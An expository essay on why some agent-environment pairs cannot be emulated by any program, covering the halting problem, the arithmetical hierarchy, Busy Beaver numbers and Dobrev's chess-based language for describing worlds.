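# Why some agent-environment pairs cannot be emulated by a program: noncomputable worlds and undecidable agent behaviour

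## What does it mean for a program to emulate an agent and its environment?

Theories of agents describe a decision-maker and its surroundings as two systems that repeatedly exchange signals, often without end. In each round, the agent sends an action and the environment sends back a percept. A chess player facing an opponent fits this description, and so does a thermostat in a room. Many such environments are easy to reproduce on a computer. But some environments that can be defined exactly in a few lines of mathematics cannot be reproduced by any program, because their definitions refer to facts that no algorithm can determine in general. Explaining why requires exact definitions of "agent", "environment" and "program", along with computability theory, the branch of mathematical logic that studies which functions a mechanical procedure can calculate.

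### The interaction cycle

The usual model comes from general reinforcement learning, which studies agents that pursue reward in environments about which the theory assumes very little. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) divides the interaction into numbered cycles. In each cycle, the agent takes an action and the environment responds with a percept, which contains an observation and usually a numerical reward. The history is the ordered sequence of actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every possible history. An environment is a rule that gives the next percept for every possible history and the action just taken. Either rule may give probabilities instead of a definite action or percept. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) requires that percepts never depend on the agent's future actions.

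The definition in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) otherwise requires only a finite set of actions and a finite set of observations, each with at least two members. Abel, Bowling and colleagues also note that swapping the two sets turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent. Any result in computability theory about environments therefore holds for policies too.

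An "agent" here is just a policy. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* distinguishes the agent function, an abstract mapping from what the agent has perceived to what it does, from the agent program that implements the mapping. An agent function can exist even if no program implements it, and everything that follows depends on this. The model is simplified in that it treats the agent as separate from its environment, whereas a real agent is part of the world it acts on, as *AIXIjs* (2017) notes. Some versions, such as the one in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), allow the interaction to end after finite time, but in the examples below it never does.

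In a small example that can be worked by hand, actions and percepts are each 0 or 1. The environment sends 1 if the agent's action differs from its previous action and 0 otherwise. For the first action, the environment treats the previous action as 0. The agent's policy is to start with 1, then repeat its last action after a percept of 1 and switch after a percept of 0.

- Cycle 1: the history is empty, so the agent plays 1. That differs from 0, so the percept is 1.
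- Cycle 2: the last percept was 1, so the agent repeats 1. Nothing has changed, so the percept is 0.

The history is now 1, 1, 1, 0 (action, percept, action, percept). In cycle 3 the agent will switch to 0 and receive a 1, and so on for ever. Both rules are deterministic, and *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) states that, in general, a deterministic policy and a deterministic environment together determine all future actions and percepts. This does not guarantee that a program can compute them.

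### Programs, and programs that never answer

A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer. In the version described in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025), the machine has an endless tape of cells, each blank or holding a 0 or a 1, a head that scans one cell at a time, and a control that is always in one of finitely many states. It follows a finite list of rules. Each rule applies to a particular state and scanned symbol, and makes the machine write a symbol or move the head one cell, then enter a specified state. When no rule applies, the machine halts, and the string under the head is its output. Python, C and even Conway's Game of Life (a grid of cells that live and die by simple rules) can compute exactly the same functions as this simple machine, given unlimited memory. So "program" can mean either a Turing machine or ordinary code.

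A program is a finite list of rules, so it can be written as a string of 0s and 1s. A single endless list can contain all the valid strings, numbered in order. Programs are therefore countable, and a program can generate the list. Given a number i and an input x, a universal machine runs program i on x, so programs can take other programs as input.

Some programs halt on every input, while others run for ever on some inputs and give no answer for them. A function is computable if some program halts on every input and returns the function's value.

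A program that emulates an endless interaction may run forever, provided that it completes every cycle. *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) describes machines that were likewise never meant to stop, and the first example prints 0, 1, 0, 1 without end. Such a machine must always go on to print another digit. Turing called a machine "circle-free" if it prints infinitely many digits and "circular" if it prints only finitely many.

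### Emulation

A program emulates a deterministic environment if, given any history that ends in an action, it halts and returns the percept the environment's rule prescribes. The same program must work for every history. *Language for Description of Worlds* (Dobrev, 2020) uses the same test and calls a world computable when a program can emulate it.

The test is hard to pass only because the histories never end. Bendersky, de la Torre and colleagues (2014) observe in *Implications of computer science principles for quantum physics* that a program can reproduce any finite string by storing it. If there are finitely many actions, a program can likewise store everything an environment could do in its first thousand or trillion cycles in a huge but finite table. An environment's behaviour over any finite number of initial cycles therefore cannot make it noncomputable.

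The test is less demanding for an agent-environment pair, because a deterministic pair produces a single history. A program emulates the pair if, given a number n, it returns the first n cycles of that history. When the policy and the environment both have programs, the pair has one too. Hutter describes two Turing machines joined by two tapes. The agent's machine writes an action on one tape, and the environment's machine reads it and writes a percept on the other, which the agent's machine then reads. Each machine also has a work tape that the other cannot read.

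To emulate a random environment, a program must match the probabilities of its outcomes, since it cannot be expected to match the outcomes themselves. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) defines an environment as computable when the probabilities of the next percept are a computable function of the history. A probability may have infinitely many digits, so "computable" here means that the program takes a history and a desired precision, say 1/2ⁿ, and returns a fraction at least that close to the true value.

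It is more sensible to require a program to approximate probabilities than to print their digits. Working with random environments involves constantly multiplying and adding probabilities (the chance of a history is the product of the chances of its steps), and a program can't always print the digits of even a simple sum. Hamkins and Nenu (2024) give an example in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* Suppose a program has to add two numbers whose digits arrive one at a time, and so far they read 0.2222 and 0.7777. If the pattern continues, the sum is 0.9999 and so on. But a later digit may produce a carry, so that the sum begins with 1, or fall short, so that it begins with 0. While the pattern continues, the program can't safely print even the first digit, though it can report at any moment that the sum is very near 1.

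A program can also emulate a random environment by producing percepts with the right frequencies. This requires a source of randomness, so de Leeuw, Moore, Shannon and Shapiro proposed in 1956 a Turing machine with an extra tape of random bits. *Towards common-sense reasoning via conditional simulation* (Freer, Roy and Tenenbaum, 2012) shows that, for finite outputs, the distributions such machines can sample are exactly those whose probabilities a program can compute.

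Suppose an environment should send a 1 with probability 1/3. A program can sample this by comparing random bits with the binary digits of 1/3, which are 0.010101..., until the first disagreement. If the random bit is 0 where 1/3 has a 1, the random number is below 1/3 and the program outputs 1. Otherwise it outputs 0. The probability of a 1 is then 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + ..., which equals 1/3. The comparison takes two bits on average, but it would never end if the random bits were 010101... forever. This has probability zero, but no program can sample 1/3 exactly and halt on every random tape. A program that halts on every tape reads at most some fixed number of bits, m, so all its probabilities are whole multiples of 1/2ᵐ, and 1/3 is not. A sampler therefore has to halt only with probability one, while a program that calculates the probabilities must always halt.

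### The coin

The simplest random environment ignores the agent and tosses a fair coin in each cycle. A program can easily emulate it by returning the exact probabilities, 1/2 for heads and 1/2 for tails, whatever the history. A program with a random tape can instead output one bit from the tape in each cycle.

Now suppose the coin is tossed forever. With probability one, no program prints the resulting sequence. Bendersky and colleagues show this by a counting argument. Any one infinite sequence has probability zero, because its first n tosses have probability 1/2ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. There are only countably many programs, so they can print only countably many sequences, and the total probability of those sequences is also zero. *Randomness?* (2019) lists incomputability among the properties of almost every sequence of tosses, along with containing each finite string infinitely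 often.

A program can emulate a fair coin even if it cannot reproduce a particular infinite sequence of flips. The environment is the rule that gives each side a probability of one half, and the sequence is one of the uncountably many results that the rule allows. Calling the coin a noncomputable environment would confuse the rule with the sequence.

A pseudorandom generator, an ordinary program whose output looks random, is not strictly equivalent to a coin. Bendersky and colleagues describe a test that takes two infinite sequences, one from a coin and one from an unknown program, and identifies which is which after reading finitely many bits. The test cannot try all programs one after another, because one might run forever without producing output. Instead it uses a method called dovetailing, running the first program for one step, then the first two for two steps, then the first three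 for three, and so on. It stops when some program has reproduced a stretch of either sequence k times as long as the program itself. Coin tosses rarely have so short a description, so for k = 11 the chance of a wrong verdict is at most about one in a thousand. The test can take far too long to be practical, but it shows that a coin and a program without random bits are different environments.

### The halting problem

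The halting problem is to decide whether a given program eventually halts on a given input. No program can do this correctly in every case, and the proof is short. Hamkins and Nenu found neither the problem nor the familiar proof in Turing's 1936 paper, which textbooks often credit with the theorem. Turing proved that closely related problems are undecidable, including whether a machine ever prints a given symbol. Stephen Kleene published the halting version in 1952, and the name "halting problem" first appeared in print in the 1950s.

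1. Suppose there is a program H that takes any program p and any input x, always halts, and correctly reports whether p halts on x.
2. Use H to build a program D. Given a program p, D calls H to find out whether p halts when its input is its own code. If H reports "halts", D goes into an endless loop. If H reports "runs for ever", D halts at once.
3. D is itself a program, so it has a code. Run D on that code.
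4. If D halts, H must have reported that it runs for ever. If D runs for ever, H must have reported that it halts. Either way H was wrong, so there is no such H.

Bédard presents the same argument as a table with a row for every program and a column for every input. D does the opposite of each diagonal entry, so it differs from every row in at least one column, yet as a program it should have a row of its own. For any particular candidate for H, the construction also yields a specific program on which the candidate either gives the wrong answer or never gives one.

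The problem is no easier for programs that take no input. For any program p and input x, there is a program that takes no input, writes x on the tape and then runs p. A method for programs without input would therefore also solve the general case.

A family of yes-or-no questions is decidable if one program answers every member correctly, and undecidable if no program does. The terms make little sense for a single question. Program number 4,817 either halts or doesn't, so either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" correctly answers whether it halts, even if nobody knows which. Finite families are likewise decidable, because some program stores the correct list of answers.

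The halting problem is undecidable, but it is semidecidable. A program can confirm that another program halts by running it until it stops, but may run for ever if it never does. No program can confirm every case of running for ever. If one could, we could alternate its steps with those of the program under examination, and whichever finished first would show whether that program halts, contradicting undecidability. The best a program can do is output "runs for ever" and change its answer if the program under examination halts. This makes the problem limit computable, as Leike and Hutter use the term, because the answer is eventually right, although nothing signals when it has become so.

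A program can run forever without repeating itself, for example by searching through larger and larger numbers for something that is not there. Programs like this cause the difficulty, while true loops are harmless, as Hamkins and Nenu point out, because a program can watch for an exact repetition and report it.

### Three questions

With these definitions, three questions about an agent and its environment come apart.

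A program that emulates an environment must give the right percept, or the right probabilities, for every history, including histories that no sensible agent would bring about.

To emulate an agent-environment pair, a program only has to reproduce the histories that the two produce together. Suppose an environment sends 0 for ever if the agent's first action is 0, and otherwise reports in each cycle n whether program n halts. No program emulates this environment, but if the agent always plays 0, the history is all 0s, which a program can easily produce. A pair can also be impossible to emulate even though its environment is computable. If the environment echoes each action, and the agent's nth action is 1 exactly when program n halts, no program can emulate the pair.

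A program that can emulate a run may still be unable to answer questions about the run's unbounded future. Suppose an environment executes one step of program n in each cycle, sending 0 until that program halts and 1 from then on. A program can emulate this environment with any computable agent for any finite number of cycles. But no program can decide, for arbitrary n, whether a 1 will ever appear, because that would solve the halting problem. By Rice's theorem, every non-trivial question about which function a program computes is also undecidable.

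## How can a world be described exactly when no program emulates it?

### More environments than programs

Most environments have no program because there are more environments than programs. Programs are countable, and Bédard numbers the strings that encode them by putting a 1 in front of each string and reading the result as a binary number, so 00 becomes 100, which is 4.

Environments can't be numbered like this. Even those that ignore the agent and send a 0 or a 1 in each cycle are too numerous. Given any numbered list of them, we can define an environment that sends, in cycle n, the opposite of what environment n on the list sends in that cycle. If the first four on the list begin 0000, 1111, 0101 and 1001, the new one begins 1010. It differs from every environment on the list in at least one cycle, so the list is incomplete. If the list contains all such environments that have programs,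 the new one has no program.

Most environments have no finite description of any kind, whether in code, English or algebra. Every such description is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet, so there are only countably many descriptions. There are uncountably many environments, so uncountably many of them have no description.

English is risky for exact descriptions, though, as Bédard shows with Berry's paradox. The phrase "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less" has nineteen syllables, so it seems to describe a number that has no description that short. A formal language avoids this by fixing in advance what each expression means. The examples here need only the language of arithmetic, which has addition, multiplication, equality, "and", "or", "not", "for every number" and "there is a number".

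There are countably many descriptions and countably many programs, so counting doesn't show that some environment has a description but no program. We need an example to show that.

### The halting quiz

The halting quiz is an environment based on a numbered list of all programs that need no input. In cycle n, the agent guesses "yes" or "no" on whether program n halts, and the environment sends 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. The environment has two actions, two percepts and no randomness, and each percept depends only on the current guess and the cycle number. Every percept has a definite value, because every program either halts or doesn't.

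No program emulates the quiz:

1. Suppose a program Q does. Given any history that ends in an action, Q halts and returns the right percept.
2. To find out whether program n halts, play n cycles of the quiz with Q as the environment, guessing "yes" every time.
3. Q's percept in cycle n is 1 if program n halts and 0 if it runs for ever.
4. This procedure finishes for every n and is always right, so it solves the halting problem. No program can do that, so Q does not exist.

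The proof holds however fast or large Q is. It also holds if Q only has to approximate the probabilities, as we allowed for random environments. In the quiz, the probability of a 1 is always either 0 or 1, so an estimate within 1/4 of the true value is enough to determine the answer.

### Defining without computing

The description of the quiz is short because it refers to facts without saying how to find them. "Program n halts" means that there is a number t such that program n stops within t steps. A program can check any particular t by running program n for t steps, but there are infinitely many values of t, so if none works, the search never ends. The description is still exact because program n either halts or doesn't, even if the search never settles which.

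This assumes classical logic, in which every program either halts or runs forever, even if nobody can tell which. A constructive mathematician accepts "A or not A" only when there is a method for establishing one or the other, and so would not agree that the quiz has a percept for every history. The literature on general reinforcement learning and the results below use classical logic.

### Counting the quantifiers

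Logicians use the arithmetical hierarchy to measure how far a definition is from being computable. It classifies definitions by how often their quantifiers, "there is" and "for every", alternate. In the version that Leike and Hutter use, a definition begins with quantifiers over the whole numbers and ends with a test that a program can always complete. A definition is Σ₁ if it has a single "there is" before the test, and Π₁ if it has a single "for every". With two alternating quantifiers, it is Σ₂ if "there is" comes first and Π₂ if "for every" does, and so on.

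Only alternations between "there is" and "for all" count. Two "there is" quantifiers in a row count as one, because they can be merged into a single quantifier over pairs of numbers. A quantifier with a limit, such as "there is a number below 1,000", doesn't count either, because a program can try every case.

Three questions about programs show how this works:

- "Program p halts" is Σ₁: there is a t such that p stops within t steps.
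- "Program p never halts" is Π₁: for every t, p is still running after t steps.
- "Program p halts on every input" is Π₂: for every input x, there is a t such that p stops on x within t steps.

The Σ₁ families are the semidecidable ones. A family that is both Σ₁ and Π₁ is decidable, because a program can alternate between searching for a t that confirms "yes" and one that refutes it.

Questions at higher levels of the hierarchy are harder to decide. A Turing machine with an oracle, a fictional device that instantly determines whether any given program halts, could decide the first two questions. For the third, it could query the oracle about each input in turn and stop if it found one on which p runs for ever, but if p halts on every input, this search never finishes. No program with a halting oracle can decide the third question for every p, and each further level likewise needs a stronger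 oracle.

Every definition in the hierarchy is a finite formula, so the hierarchy contains only countably many environments, and most environments lie outside it. The halting quiz is near the bottom of the hierarchy, one unbounded quantifier away from being computable.

### A program that revises its answers

Because the quiz is so low in the hierarchy, a program can eventually get the quiz's percepts right. The program drafts the history in stages. At stage k, it runs each of the first n programs for k steps, assumes that any program still running will never halt, and fills in the percepts accordingly.

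Suppose program 1 halts after 6 steps, program 2 never halts, program 3 halts after 107 steps, and the agent always guesses "yes". The draft of the first three percepts is 0, 0, 0 through stage 5, becomes 1, 0, 0 at stage 6, and becomes 1, 0, 1 at stage 107, where it stays. If the agent's guesses depended on earlier percepts, a change in cycle 1 could change all its later guesses, and the program writing the draft would have to redo it from that point. The draft would still settle, because the program's answer to each halting question changes at most once.

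The quiz is therefore limit computable, like the halting problem. Leike and Hutter compare such a program to an anytime algorithm, which we can stop at any time to get a preliminary answer. But the program does not emulate the quiz, because an emulator has to send a percept in finite time and go on to the next cycle, and this program can never safely send the 0 for program 2.

In the hierarchy, limit computable families are those that are both Σ₂ and Π₂. Suppose a revising program's answers eventually settle. They settle on "yes" exactly when there is a stage after which every answer is "yes", which is the Σ₂ form. This is equivalent to saying that every stage has a later one at which the answer is "yes", which is the Π₂ form.

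Even revising programs fail a slightly different quiz, in which the agent guesses in cycle n whether program n halts on every input. Suppose a program R eventually settles on the right answer for every program. Build a program P that takes a number x, runs R on P's own code, and halts as soon as R outputs "no" at some stage after x. (Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that P can use its own code.) If R settles on "no", it outputs "no" at some stage after every x, so P halts on every input and R is wrong. If R settles on "yes", P runs forever on any x later than the last "no", so R is wrong again. The new quiz also has an exact one-sentence description, but no program eventually settles on the right value for every percept.

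### Why one hard question isn't enough

A single yes-or-no question, however difficult, cannot make an environment noncomputable. As with program number 4,817 earlier, one of two trivial programs gives the right answer, even if nobody can tell which.

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes a 25-state Turing machine that goes through these even numbers and halts if it finds one that is not such a sum. Suppose an environment sends 1 for ever if this machine halts and 0 for ever if it doesn't. Either "always send 1" or "always send 0" is a program that emulates this environment perfectly, so the environment is computable.

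The same is true even when a standard set of axioms cannot settle the question. The usual example is a machine that lists every proof in a theory and halts if it finds a contradiction. If the theory is consistent, the machine runs for ever. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that the machine runs for ever. Such machines don't have to be very large. bbchallenge's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly bulletin from an online collaboration on small Turing machines, announced two new ones in February 2026, both of which run for ever. The first has 372 states, and Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, cannot settle whether it halts. The second has 493 states, and the usual axioms of set theory cannot settle whether it halts, even with an extra axiom about very large infinite sets. A simple program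 can still emulate an environment that reports for ever whether the 372-state machine halts, by always sending 0.

Computability depends on whether a program exists, even if no one can identify it, and not on what anyone can prove about it.

Adding more questions doesn't make a problem noncomputable as long as there are finitely many, because a program can store all the answers. Leike and Hutter, for example, ask how hard it is to compute the best policy for an agent that lives for a fixed number of cycles, m. Only finitely many policies differ over m cycles, so a program can store the best one. To get a meaningful result, they have to ask for one program that takes any m and returns a policy for it. Chess is also finite, so a program could store its answers too.

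For the first thousand cycles of the halting quiz, the stored table needs only ten bits, enough to record how many of the first thousand programs halt (a number from 0 to 1,000). A program containing this number can run all thousand programs side by side until that many have halted, and the rest never will. No finite number of bits is enough for the whole quiz. A noncomputable environment must contain infinitely many questions, because a program can store the answers to any finite set. Many environments with infinitely many questions (whether n is prime, for example) are still computable.

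### How long would a program have to wait?

The program with the ten-bit number is correct, but it has to wait for the slowest of the programs that halt. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó defined a function that measures how long such waits can be. Its value, the Busy Beaver number S(n), is the largest number of steps taken by any Turing machine with n states and two symbols that halts when started on a tape full of 0s. In Radó's version, a machine writes a symbol, moves and changes state in a single step.

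The two-state winner is small enough to run by hand. In state A, it writes a 1, moves right if it scanned a 0 or left if it scanned a 1, and enters state B. In state B, it also writes a 1. It then moves left and returns to A if it scanned a 0, or halts if it scanned a 1. From a tape of 0s, it halts on its sixth step and leaves four 1s. No two-state machine that halts runs for longer, so S(2) = 6.

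If we could compute S, we could solve the halting problem by running any n-state machine for S(n) steps. If it hadn't halted by then, it never would. Scott Aaronson notes in *The Busy Beaver Frontier* that any upper bound on S would also work, so no program can compute one. S also eventually overtakes every computable function f, because a machine can write n on the tape, compute f(n) and then idle for more than f(n) steps before halting. Writing n takes only about log n states and computing f takes a fixed number, so for large n the machine has far fewer than n states but runs for more than f(n) steps.

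No computable deadline lets a program emulate the halting quiz. Suppose an emulator runs program n for f(n) steps and then assumes that it will never halt, where f is any computable function, however fast it grows. The emulator must be wrong about infinitely many programs, because if it were wrong about only finitely many, we could store the corrections in a table and so solve the halting problem.

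This matters even for machines with few states. The known values are 1, 6, 21 and 107 for S(1) to S(4), and 47,176,870 for S(5). Allen Brady, who proved the value of S(4), predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove S(5). The bbchallenge collaboration proved it in 2024, with a proof checked by computer. There are more than 16 trillion five-state machines, and Blanchard and colleagues describe how the proof reduces them to 181,385,789 cases and determines whether each one halts.

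Running a machine can never prove that it won't halt, so most of the work went into finding other proofs. The main method was to find a set of configurations (the tape, the head's position and the state) that includes the starting one and no halting one, and in which every configuration leads to another in the set at the machine's next step. A machine with such a set never halts. Programs found these sets for large families of machines, but 13 machines needed individual proofs. One of these falls into a repeating pattern only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps, too many to reach by simple simulation.

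At six states, the numbers become too large for ordinary notation. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) explains the notation that replaces it. 10↑↑n stands for a tower of n tens, each the exponent of the one below. 10↑↑2 is ten billion, and 10↑↑3 is a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. The number of digits in 10↑↑4 is greater than the number of atoms in the universe. In 2022 the record for six states passed 10↑↑15. In June 2025 a contributor to bbchallenge who goes by mxdys raised it to more than 10↑↑10,000,000, and about a week later to more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.1, according to bbchallenge's *BB(6)*. Reading that last expression from right to left, the value of a tower of about eight tens is the height of a second tower, whose value is the height of a third.

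Even the first of those 2025 records is hard to convey. In *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, Aaronson recalls that when a journalist asked for an intuitive sense of its size, he replied that with that many grains of sand, you could fill about that many copies of the observable universe. The joke is correct because dividing such a number by the number of grains that fit in one universe hardly changes it.

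In the comments on the same post, Shawn Ligocki, who has held the six-state record several times, explains how such small machines run for so long. Each record machine repeatedly applies a fast-growing function to a number on its tape and checks a remainder after each round, halting if the remainder has a particular value. For the five-state winner, the function is essentially multiplication; for the 2022 machine, it is exponentiation; and for the latest machine, it builds towers of exponents.

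The June 2025 record still stood in November 2026, though the true value of S(6) could be larger. On October 30, 2026, 608 six-state machines remained undecided, counting equivalent ones once. bbchallenge notes that AI had helped with many of the most recent cases. The best known of the undecided machines, Antihydra, almost certainly runs forever, but proving it means solving a problem much like the Collatz conjecture, which is about what happens when you repeatedly halve a number if it is even, or triple it and add one if it is odd.

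Each Busy Beaver number is computable on its own, because some program prints it. But Aaronson shows that any sound theory whose axioms a program can list proves the values of only finitely many of them. If a machine with k states searches for a contradiction in the theory, then a proof of the value of S(k), the kth Busy Beaver number, or of any later one would let the theory prove that this machine runs for ever, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

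### The same quiz with different agents

All of this concerns the quiz as an environment. The history that it produces with one particular agent can be much easier to emulate.

We can add a third action to the quiz, called "leave", after which the environment sends 0 forever. As with the earlier agent that always played 0, the environment is noncomputable, but a short program can print the history of an agent that leaves in cycle 1 and repeats that action in every later cycle.

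An agent that stays and always guesses "no" has a very simple policy, but it receives a 1 in cycle n exactly when program n runs for ever, so a program that printed its percepts would solve the halting problem. Every agent that answers all the questions produces a noncomputable history, however it chooses its answers. A "yes" followed by a 1, or a "no" followed by a 0, shows that the program halts, and the other two combinations show that it doesn't. An agent that always guessed correctly would receive only 1s, which is a computable sequence of percepts, but its actions would then give the answers.

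The table covers every combination. The "echo" environment sends the agent's action back as the percept, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no".

| Agent | Agent computable? | Environment | Environment computable? | History computable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses "no" | Yes | Echo | Yes | Yes |
| Leaves at once | Yes | Quiz with an exit | No | Yes |
| Always guesses "no" | Yes | Quiz | No | No |
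| Says "no" until it receives a 1, then gives the correct answer in every cycle | No | Always sends 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Gives the correct answer in every cycle | No | Echo | Yes | No |
| Leaves at once, but would give correct answers if it ever received a 1 | No | Quiz with an exit | No | Yes |
| Gives the correct answer in every cycle | No | Quiz | No | No |

The agent that waits for a 1 has a noncomputable policy because a policy must give an action for every history, including those that contain a 1. Those histories never occur in an environment that sends only 0s. In the second-to-last row, no program emulates either the agent or the environment, but together they produce the same history as the agent that leaves.

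The history is guaranteed to be computable only when the agent and the environment both have programs that always answer. For example, an agent program might, in cycle n, run program n to completion before acting. This code looks like a policy and works until it reaches a program that never halts. The agent then never acts again, the environment has nothing to respond to, and the history breaks off mid-cycle.

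## Why can chess be emulated when other worlds described in the same way cannot?

*Language for Description of Worlds*, the 2020 preprint whose test for a computable world appeared earlier, starts with ordinary chess and adds a few constructions that also allow worlds no program can emulate. A noncomputable environment therefore doesn't have to be a quiz about programs. Dimiter Dobrev of the Bulgarian Academy of Sciences wrote the preprint and later published the work in two parts. In *Language for Description of Worlds. Part 1*, Dobrev (2022) looks for a language that can describe more than computable functions, the only functions a programming language can describe. In *Language for Description of Worlds. Part 2*, Dobrev (2023) develops this language by working through chess. Dobrev eventually wants an AI program to find such descriptions by itself, so each description consists of small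 modules that a program could discover one at a time.

### One square at a time

In Dobrev's chess world, the agent sees only one square of the board. It can move its gaze one square left, right, forward or backward, lift the piece it sees, and put a lifted piece down. At first there is no opponent, so the agent moves a white piece, turns the board around and moves a black one. Actions and percepts each come from an alphabet of four symbols. The cycles come in groups of three, with one for looking sideways, one for looking forward or backward, and one for lifting or dropping a piece. Two symbols are therefore enough for all six actions, and the other two mean doing nothing.

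A table listing every state and what follows from it would describe this world, but it would be too large for any computer to store. Dobrev puts the number of chess positions at around 10⁴⁵, and the table would need 64 times as many rows because the state also includes where the agent is looking.

Dobrev's description is far shorter. It uses event-driven models, which are small graphs that change state only when particular events happen. The model that tracks the agent's column, for example, has eight states and two events, "left" and "right", and "left" is impossible in state 1. There are 24 models in all:

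- Five describe general patterns, such as the column, the row and the three-cycle rhythm.
- Nine describe how the pieces move. Pawns need four of these, because their moves depend on their colour and on whether they have moved before.
- Ten produce the patterns of symbols by which the agent can recognise properties such as "white" and "knight". If two of them call for different symbols in the same cycle, a vote among the active properties decides.

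Lifting the king starts a model with nine states, arranged like the king's square and its eight neighbours. The agent can't look beyond these squares until it puts the king down, and putting it back where it was doesn't count as a move.

Two arrays store what changes during play, one for the contents of the 64 squares and the other for the lifted piece. Six rules supply the remaining changes. For example, one rule gives a square the property "lifted" when the agent picks up the piece there. A program in Prolog, a logic programming language, runs the solitaire world with an agent that plays at random.

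### The rule about check

This version lacks an opponent and the rule that players may not leave their own king open to capture. To add them, Dobrev uses "algorithm" unusually broadly to mean an event-driven model with a starting event and one or more endings. An execution is a stretch of the interaction that begins with the starting event, follows the model and reaches an ending. A pancake recipe is an algorithm in this sense, and making the pancakes is an execution of it.

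The check rule refers to a simple algorithm in which, after the move, the agent switches sides, lifts an enemy piece and puts it down on the king. The move is illegal if an execution of this algorithm exists. In the two-player world the agent can never switch sides, so it can never carry out the algorithm, but the rule depends only on whether the algorithm would succeed if switching were possible. The Prolog program omits this rule and lets players move into check.

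The operation "opponent executes an algorithm" introduces the opponent. After each of the agent's moves, the opponent lifts a black piece and moves it.

On a chessboard, a program can easily find out whether any enemy piece can capture the king. But Dobrev also uses the language that describes chess to describe a Turing machine. A counter with no first or last value tracks the machine's position on an endless tape, an array holds the symbols on the tape, and a second model has four states for each of the machine's commands. An execution of the resulting algorithm exists exactly when the machine halts. So a program that could determine, for every algorithm in the language, whether an execution exists would solve the halting problem.

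These questions are still semidecidable, because a program can try every execution of one step, then every execution of two steps, and so on, until it finds one that succeeds. A program has to do the same kind of search before it can carry out the opponent's operation.

Dobrev correctly concludes that the language can describe worlds that no program can emulate, but the argument combines three obstacles that need different remedies: an incomplete description, a noncomputable world, and the lack of a general method for turning descriptions into programs.

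### An opponent whose moves are left open

The rules of chess determine which moves Black may make, but not which one Black will make. The two-player description therefore fits many environments, one for each policy that Black might follow. We have to choose one of these environments before we can emulate it. Dobrev accepts that a program for the two-player world must contain a program that plays chess.

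Chess is a computable environment when the opponent is any chess program, even one that lists its legal moves in alphabetical order and plays the first. The warning about noncomputable agents in the preprint's introduction is correct, but the claim in its outline that agents "will make the world non-computable" is too broad, because agents with computable policies do not.

In a single game of limited length, a finite table can store the replies of any deterministic opponent. Such an opponent can be noncomputable only over an endless series of games. For example, Black could answer White's first move in game n by advancing the king's pawn one square if program n halts, and the queen's pawn one square if it doesn't. Both replies are always legal, so the rules of chess permit this opponent, but no program can emulate it.

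Dobrev also notes that an opponent's policy might be deterministic but too complicated for us to describe. Such a policy can still be computable, so the difficulty is practical.

### A rule with infinitely many questions

A complete description can include a rule that refers to halting without making the world noncomputable. For example, a version of chess could make castling legal if program number 4,817 halts and illegal otherwise. Because the rule depends on a single yes-or-no question, either an ordinary chess program with castling or one without it emulates this game perfectly.

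A world can be noncomputable only if its rule depends on the answers to infinitely many questions, and Dobrev's constructions are enough to build such a world. In one example, the agent has an endless tape to write on and can put a piece down only if a universal machine, started on a copy of the tape, eventually halts. The agent can write any program's code on the tape, try to put the piece down, and learn from the next percept whether that program halts. This world is the halting quiz with the agent choosing the questions, so no program can emulate it either.

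The rule in this world is a single short sentence about one fixed machine. It leads to infinitely many questions because the tape can be in infinitely many configurations when the agent tries to put the piece down.

### No general translator

Even if every world in some collection is computable, there may be no way to get from its description to its program. For each program p, let W(p) be the world that sends 1 forever if p halts and 0 forever if it doesn't. Every one of these worlds is computable, because it depends on a single question. But no program can translate the descriptions into emulators:

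1. Suppose a translator T takes the description of any W(p) and returns a program that emulates it.
2. To find out whether p halts, write down the description of W(p), which takes only a moment, and give it to T.
3. Run the resulting emulator for one cycle. If it sends 1, p halts, and if it sends 0, p runs forever.
4. This would solve the halting problem, so T does not exist.

Dobrev's point that "in the general case" the algorithm in a rule may be a Turing machine leads most directly to this result, which concerns the language as a whole. To show that a particular world is noncomputable, we also need something like the rule with the tape.

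*Regular Boardgames* (2017) presents a more restrictive language that avoids the difficulty. It covers only games on finite boards, but it can express the full rules of chess. A program can always check whether a description in this language defines a proper game. This problem is PSPACE-complete, so the memory it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the description's length, though the time may grow exponentially. The restriction means that the language can't describe an endless tape.

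### Why finiteness helps

A deterministic machine with N possible states either halts within N steps or runs forever. A state here includes everything that affects what happens next, such as the contents of the memory and the current position in the program. If the machine hasn't halted after N steps, it has gone through N + 1 states, counting the one it started in, so at least one of the N possible states has occurred twice. Because the machine is deterministic, whatever followed that state the first time will follow it again, and the machine will repeat the same loop forever.

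For example, suppose a machine holds a number from 0 to 7. At each step it doubles the number, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 8, and it halts if it reaches 0. Starting from 2, it goes to 5, 3, 7 and then 7 again, so we know after four steps that it will never reach 0.

A program can therefore decide whether any such machine halts by running it for N steps and checking whether it has halted. The argument doesn't apply to a Turing machine. Its tape has no limit, so there is no N, and it can keep reaching new configurations.

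Dobrev's check rule depends on whether at least one of many possible executions succeeds. A program can decide this too, because the number of states is finite. If a successful execution passes through the same state twice, removing the steps in between gives a shorter one that still succeeds. The shortest successful execution therefore never repeats a state and has fewer than N steps, so a program can determine whether a successful execution exists by trying every execution with fewer than N steps.

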